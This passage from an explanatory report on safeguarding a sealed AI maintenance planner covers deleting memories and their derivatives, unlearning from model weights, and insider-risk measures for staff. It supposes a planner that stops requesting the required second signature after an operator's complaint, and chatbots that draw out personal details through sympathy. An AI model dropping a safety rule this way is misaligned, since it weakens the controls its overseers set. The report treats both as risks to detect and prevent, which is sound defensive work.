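The remedy that Ameur and colleagues propose is to encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its parents. When the company destroys the key to the original message, every summary and fact that derives from it becomes unreadable at once, including copies in old backups, and nobody has to find them. In the same test, the attacker then recovered none of the 71 secrets. The company has to install this before the spill, though, and it loses some harmless memories too. If it forgets a fraction p of all messages at random, a note that the planner wrote from f messages survives with a probability of about

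(1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, a note written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and a summary written from 130 has a 27% chance. The measured losses were similar, at 3.8% of memories when the model saw four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The planner should therefore write its notes from short stretches of conversation. It can also rewrite lost summaries from the messages that remain.

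Deleting every copy of a secret may not be enough, because other remarks can imply it. A model might infer a colleague's diagnosis from shift swaps on clinic days, a request for lighter duties and a question about parking near the door. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, invented 456 secrets that could be inferred in this way and spread the evidence over simulated conversations lasting one to three months. They deleted the disclosure and everything derived from it, then gave a model the surviving evidence directly. The model could still work out 85 to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model used. After ten more messages were deleted, chosen by a language model from twenty candidates, it could still work out 39 to 76%. On average, deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough to prevent the inference.

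The researchers deliberately gave every secret a trail of related records, so the figures don't show how many real secrets have one. They do show that asking the planner is a poor way to check whether a secret can still be recovered. In the simplest memory system, after the disclosure was gone, the assistant's own search found enough to answer 57 to 60% of the questions, while the surviving records contained enough to answer 96 to 99%. An auditor should collect the related records and give them directly to a model, as Zhang and colleagues did.

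An append-only provenance database seems to rule out real deletion, and *Always-On Agents* describes this conflict as unresolved. As with the conversation log, keeping the text out of the record avoids most of the conflict. W3C's format can record when an entity stops existing, so after deleting the note the company would add wasInvalidatedBy(note-88, cleanup-5, 2026-11-20T10:30:00). An auditor can then see that the note existed and when it was deleted, but not its contents.

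The company can rehearse all this with canary facts. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that plants canaries, deletes them in five ways and then probes for traces in the original text and in the summaries. One way is to replace every instance of the canary with the word "redacted", to check whether the model can infer the canary from the surrounding words.

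### When the remark has reached the weights

Deleting text doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Suppose a transcript used in October's training run contained the colleague's diagnosis, and the company discovers this in December, after another run in November. The provenance record shows which runs used the transcript, so the company can go back to the September checkpoint and repeat both runs without it.

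It should also remove any text that repeats the diagnosis. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) argues that deleting a message from a conversation should include deleting the messages that derive from it. The same applies to training data, since the planner may have mentioned the colleague's appointments in a handover report that went into November's run.

If the company finds all such text, the new weights contain no trace of the diagnosis, but the company has to pay for two training runs. It could lower the cost by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on for each month's material. If it trains each add-on independently, it can discard October's and keep the others.

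Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by altering the finished model until it behaves as though it had never seen the text. One simple version reverses the sign of the usual training step:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + η · ∇ℓ(θ(k), x)

Here x is the unwanted text, and each step makes its words less probable. Like subtracting an old message's share of a training step, this doesn't restore the earlier weights once training has continued. It also targets one wording, so the planner might no longer complete the sentence that disclosed the diagnosis but still keep the colleague off heavy work. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on editing facts in a model's weights, which found that a fact's consequences can persist after the edit.

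Too much unlearning can also reveal what was removed. If the planner assigns a near-zero probability to one four-digit alarm code and roughly equal probabilities to all the others, anyone who can read those probabilities can identify the real code.

The recovery rates from the experiments on stored notes don't measure how much a model's weights retain after unlearning, so the company would have to measure this itself. It could train a copy of the planner on 20 canary facts, unlearn them, and then question it alongside a copy that never saw them. If the unlearned copy names the canaries more often than the other, or noticeably avoids them, the unlearning has left a trace. The company should repeat the test after the next training run, in case related text brings the facts back.

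For the complaint about signatures, a good result on that test is probably enough. If the planner requests the second signature as reliably as the untouched copy does, a faint trace of somebody's irritation does no harm. For the diagnosis, the company should go back to the September checkpoint.

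## Preparing and supervising the staff

The water company loses two training runs by going back to the September checkpoint. It would have kept both if nobody had told the planner about the colleague's diagnosis. The company can prevent some such remarks by preparing its staff. Most advice on doing this comes from research on insider threats, which is largely about thieves, saboteurs and spies.

### Malicious and unintentional insiders

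CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insiders since 2001. The seventh edition of its handbook, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), defines an insider threat as the potential for someone with past or present authorised access to use it, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. Insider risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its impact.

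An operator's motive doesn't affect what the planner saves, but it matters when the company chooses its measures. Rules and training help an operator who only wants to finish the shift on time, but they do little to stop one who wants a valve to fail.

CERT has paid more attention to malicious insider threats than to accidental ones. *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats 4th Edition* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012) named accidental threats as one of five patterns but concentrated on theft of intellectual property, sabotage and fraud. The 2021 edition includes unintentional incidents among its seven scenarios and draws on more than 3,000 cases, in all of which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Selecting cases this way yields dependable facts about embezzlers, but it leaves out incidents that never reach a court, such as an operator complaining to a maintenance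 planner.

Figures on how often insiders cause harm are old and come partly from sources with a commercial interest. Gardner and colleagues quote a 2017 US survey in which respondents knew or suspected that insiders had caused 20% of electronic crimes. CERT's institute ran the survey with the US Secret Service and *CSO* magazine, and Forcepoint, a security vendor, sponsored it. They also quote the Ponemon Institute, a research firm whose studies security vendors often pay for. It found that 60% of the organisations it surveyed in 2019 had at least 20 insider incidents a year, and that incidents involving malicious insiders cost an average of $756,760 each.

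Both surveys predate ChatGPT and depend on what the respondents had noticed. Neither figure is a rate per employee, and a survey of crimes leaves out honest remarks by definition.

### How organisations miss what is in front of them

High-security organisations can be especially bad at anticipating threats from their own staff. A casino assumes that some of its staff will steal, but a nuclear plant with loyal, carefully vetted employees may assume that only other organisations have this problem. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases that contradict the nuclear plant's assumption. In one, an insider placed explosives directly on the steel pressure vessel head of a nuclear reactor and set them off, apparently to send management a message rather than to spread radioactivity.

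In other organisations, people see warning signs but nobody acts on them. Training slides by Bunn and Sagan (2018), *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, include the case of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard him express alarming views, yet the army's written evaluations of him were favourable.

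The same thing could happen at the water company, with much lower stakes. Three people on the day shift might notice that the planner has stopped mentioning the second signature, and each might assume that the safety office had approved the change. The company should tell staff that a change in the planner's behavior is worth reporting even when it seems convenient.

### Elicitation by a friendly machine

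Counterintelligence agencies such as the FBI warn staff about elicitation, which means drawing information out of people through seemingly ordinary conversation. A skilled elicitor rarely asks for a secret directly. They may flatter an engineer, share a small confidence hoping to get one back, or get a detail slightly wrong on purpose so that the engineer corrects it. Each reply seems harmless, and the engineer may never realise that the conversation had a purpose.

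A chatbot can do much of this without any purpose. If the planner wrongly schedules pump 4 for Thursday, the operator might reply that the contractor can't come because someone broke into the van and took the site keys. This mistake works like an elicitor's false statement. Developers also train chatbots to be agreeable and to keep track of a conversation, so the planner may answer with sympathy and ask what happened next.

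The setting also encourages people to confide. Kantor (2026), in *Conversational AI is a Privacy Trap that's Easy to Ignore*, describes an "intimacy trap", in which a chat window feels confidential because there is "No meeting room, no cc list, no audit trail". Kantor, who leads an AI team at a Canadian university, argues from experience rather than an experiment. But the claim is consistent with the randomised study by Zhan and colleagues, in which sympathetic chatbots collected far more personal details than ordinary ones. All this evidence comes from connected products, though a chat window probably feels at least as private to someone working at night on a sealed site.

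Training on elicitation usually teaches staff to be wary of curious strangers, and an operator has no reason to see the planner as one. The company could also teach staff that a question from the planner doesn't mean the job requires an answer.

### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recorder in a company conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had filmed the engineer near it about six times that month. The engineer was not authorized to enter the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which the FBI says recorded the engineer coming in and checking behind the television.

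These are allegations, and the complaint doesn't explain what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that in November a judge set bail at $1 million, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

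OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no sign of improper access to its model weights, source code or customer data. If that account is right, conversation in a meeting room was easier to get at than the files. The engineer evidently entered the room without authorisation, though by then the company was watching to see who came back. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, report that researchers want tighter controls on what employees of AI companies can access. At a sealed site, these controls should also cover rooms, especially the one with the maintenance console. Someone should also check that the doors are locked, since a list of authorised people doesn't show this.

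The other case involves a senior official who had permission to use ChatGPT. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of the tool. Politico broke the story in January 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the documents were marked "for official use only", but none was classified. Later accounts have blurred that distinction, and Kantor, for example, calls the files classified.

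The uploads set off several automatic security warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) explains that CISA blocked ChatGPT for its staff, but Gottumukkala had a temporary exception. In MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*, a spokeswoman describes the use as "short-term and limited" and says it was subject to controls from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters in late February. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) calls the move the latest shake-up at the agency.

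The exception plainly covered the tool, but it is less clear whether it covered those documents. Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, focused on that gap in a letter to Gottumukkala. He asked why the director had needed the public version, what limits and guidance came with the permission, which documents were entered into it, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them.

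Those questions would make a good form for the water company to fill in before it grants an exception. If a plant manager wanted to add lines to the planner's instructions without review during a flood, the form would state which instructions the exception covers, when it ends, and who will check them afterwards. Exceptions for senior staff need more care, because managers are harder to refuse and staff give more weight to what they say. The alarms at CISA worked, and the review took place at the department, one level above the person under review. At the water company, a warning about the plant manager's account should likewise go to someone who doesn't report to the plant manager.

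### A literature about leaks and attacks

Both cases concern information leaking out, through a hidden recorder or a connected chatbot. The insider-risk literature is also mostly about leaks, along with deliberate damage. In the 2017 survey, the four most common insider incidents were all exposures or compromises of records. CERT's handbook has 22 recommended practices, including one on stopping people from taking data out. None is specifically about staff who contaminate a system they are trying to serve, though the practice on controlling changes to systems comes close.

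The mismatch matters because some standard advice could make the problem worse. Insider programmes look for suspicious or disruptive behaviour, and they might flag an operator who complains about the two-signature rule as disgruntled. But the water company's problem is that the planner may act on the complaint. If managers start treating complaints as a warning sign, operators will complain in places where nothing is logged.

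*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, argues that human factors and social science are critical to the field and that purely technical defences aren't enough. The same is true of sealed AI systems, but the evidence for any particular measure has to come from other sources, usually from a different kind of workplace.

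### Short rules with examples

"Do not enter inappropriate information" is a short rule, but an operator can't apply it. Examples make the line visible:

| What the operator wants to tell the planner | What to do |
|---|---|
| "Pump 4 rattles when it runs fast" | Say it |
| "The inspection has moved to Monday" | Say it, and name whoever told you |
| "Two signatures for every valve is a waste of time" | Tell the safety office, which can change the rule |
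| "Everyone on nights has agreed one signature is enough" | Don't say it; nobody on nights can agree to that |
| "Sam has another hospital appointment on Thursday" | Say "Sam is unavailable on Thursday" |
| "This is the last run of the test" | Don't say it |

Some evidence suggests that people need examples. Kantor gives audiences ten situations in which someone uses AI at work and asks them to hold up a green, yellow or red card for each. Their answers are inconsistent, even among informed professionals. Kantor doesn't report whether the exercise changes what people do afterwards, so the company would have to test that itself. For example, if 44 of 200 sampled messages contained outside facts before the training and 22 of 200 did afterwards, the rate would have fallen from 22% to 11%. The margin of error on that 11-point fall is about seven points either way, or more if a few operators wrote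 most of the messages.

Writing and teaching the rules might take a day, but keeping them short and current is harder. The Marine Corps' *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide to the Pentagon's unclassified AI system, has a useful section that pairs common errors with ways to avoid them. But the order of January 2026 barred all personally identifiable information, and by late November the guide permitted 36 categories of it. "Medical Information" is now permitted, while "Protected Health Information", which includes medical records, is still prohibited. A marine who learned the rules in spring would now have them wrong, and one who reads them today may still hesitate over a colleague's sick note. The guide advises against submitting material in doubtful cases.

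That default is sensible for protecting secrets but less so for a maintenance planner, which needs information about the rattle in pump 4. The water company should tell staff to ask the shift supervisor when in doubt. It should also print the date on the card and replace every card when a rule changes.

### A separate system for idle chat

The company could put a second chatbot in the break room for jokes, football and complaints. A small downloadable model on one desktop computer would be enough. It should have no network link to the planner and no shared memory, and its transcripts should never go into the planner's training folder.

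No published trial seems to show that staff would use a separate chatbot for conversation. If they did, it would keep their remarks from reaching the planner and changing it. It would also divert companionable talk, which contained the most personal data in the donated ChatGPT histories. But Bloomberg Law notes that officials and company staff keep turning to public chatbots even when their employers provide approved ones. People use whatever is convenient, and on a night shift that is the planner, which is already open on the desk.

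The computer for a break-room chatbot is cheap, but somebody has to look after it. On a secure site, staff who gossip with the chatbot will soon tell it things like alarm codes and colleagues' diagnoses, so it needs the same physical protection as the planner and has to clear its memory every night. Staff may also tell it things that the planner needs to know. For example, an operator who mentions a rattling pump to the chatbot may feel that they have reported it.

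With fairly little effort, the company can check whether the desktop reduces idle chat with the planner by marking such chat in samples of the planner's log from the months before and after the desktop is introduced. If the share of idle chat hardly changes, the company should remove the desktop. A large site with a friendly voice assistant has more to gain from the desktop than a small site where operators type a few lines a night.

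### Rotation

Auditors like rotation because a clerk has trouble hiding a theft once a colleague takes over the books. With the planner, rotation keeps one operator's ratings from dominating. If four operators take turns, each supplies about a quarter of the night's ratings. A newcomer may also notice an odd habit the planner has picked up that the regular operator no longer sees.

This is reasoning by analogy, and it appears nobody has tested it with an AI system. Rotation does not correct an opinion that everybody shares, since four operators who dislike the two-signature rule will still bias the planner against it. It can also bring in more outside information, because an operator from another treatment works, like the supplier's engineer, knows that site's habits. Where staff have different clearances, moving people between posts carries secrets across the barriers the clearances are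 supposed to maintain.

An operator who has spent five years on nights can hear a failing bearing, and with rotation the company would lose that skill for part of every month. The company can get most of the benefit of rotation without moving anyone by giving each operator's ratings the same total weight in training, however many they submit. Rotation is worth adding only if the company already rotates staff for other reasons, such as reducing fatigue.

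### A second person for memory changes

Having the safety office approve changes to the planner's working rules is a form of separation of duties, which Gardner and colleagues include among CERT's 22 practices. It works against both kinds of insider, because a saboteur needs an accomplice and an honest operator has a colleague who may notice the mistake. CERT bases its support on cases of theft and sabotage, but separation of duties depends little on motive, so this measure probably transfers better than the others.

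The second reviewer must be able to disagree with the first. If each misses 10% of bad edits independently, only 1% get past both. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, 10% still get through. Two operators from the same night shift would make a poor pair because they share the same irritations.

At the water company, a reviewer who sees 40 dull edits a day will start approving them without checking, and during a flood somebody will ask to skip the second signature. Bunn and Sagan caution against assuming that people follow security rules, especially rules that slow down their work. Requiring a second signature only for changes to working rules would reduce the reviewer's load.

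The records office can also test reviewers by slipping 20 unauthorised rule changes into the queue each month, with the software set to discard them whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves six, about 30% of bad edits are probably getting through. If the reviewer stops all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so one good month doesn't prove that the reviewer is reliable. Staff should know that these tests happen and that a poor result leads to a shorter queue or better training, because otherwise reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting everything.

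### Reporting without penalty

If an operator types the chlorine store's new alarm code into the AI system, the clean-up is much easier when they report it before going home. The Marine Corps guide warns that submitting prohibited data is a security violation that leads to administrative or disciplinary action. The warning may deter some careless pasting, but someone who has just made the mistake may keep quiet for fear of a disciplinary hearing.

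Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report unintentional violations to NASA, which isn't the regulator, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty. The scheme shows that professionals will report their own mistakes in large numbers when the terms are clear and the reports go to someone who can't punish them. Gardner and colleagues also report that insider misbehaviour is less common where staff feel that their organisation supports them. That is only a correlation, and well-behaved staff may simply receive more support.

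The company gives up some power to punish, and it has to answer reports quickly or staff will stop making them. It should publish where the protection ends. The protection could reasonably cover unintentional disclosures that the operator reports within a day or so of noticing them, but not deliberate sabotage or any attempt to conceal an earlier mistake. One manager who uses a report in a pay review could destroy the arrangement. A manager with a target for fewer reports will get fewer, whether or not staff are disclosing less.

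Even staff who trust the scheme will report only what they recognise as a mistake. The night operator would probably report the alarm code but not the complaint about signatures, because that felt like conversation. The safety office can use its random samples of the log to estimate how many spills go unreported. If its readers find ten spills in a quarter and staff had reported only three of them, the office should ask about the other seven without blame. The card needs better examples if the operators didn't realise anything was wrong, but if they realised and kept quiet, they don't yet believe the promise.
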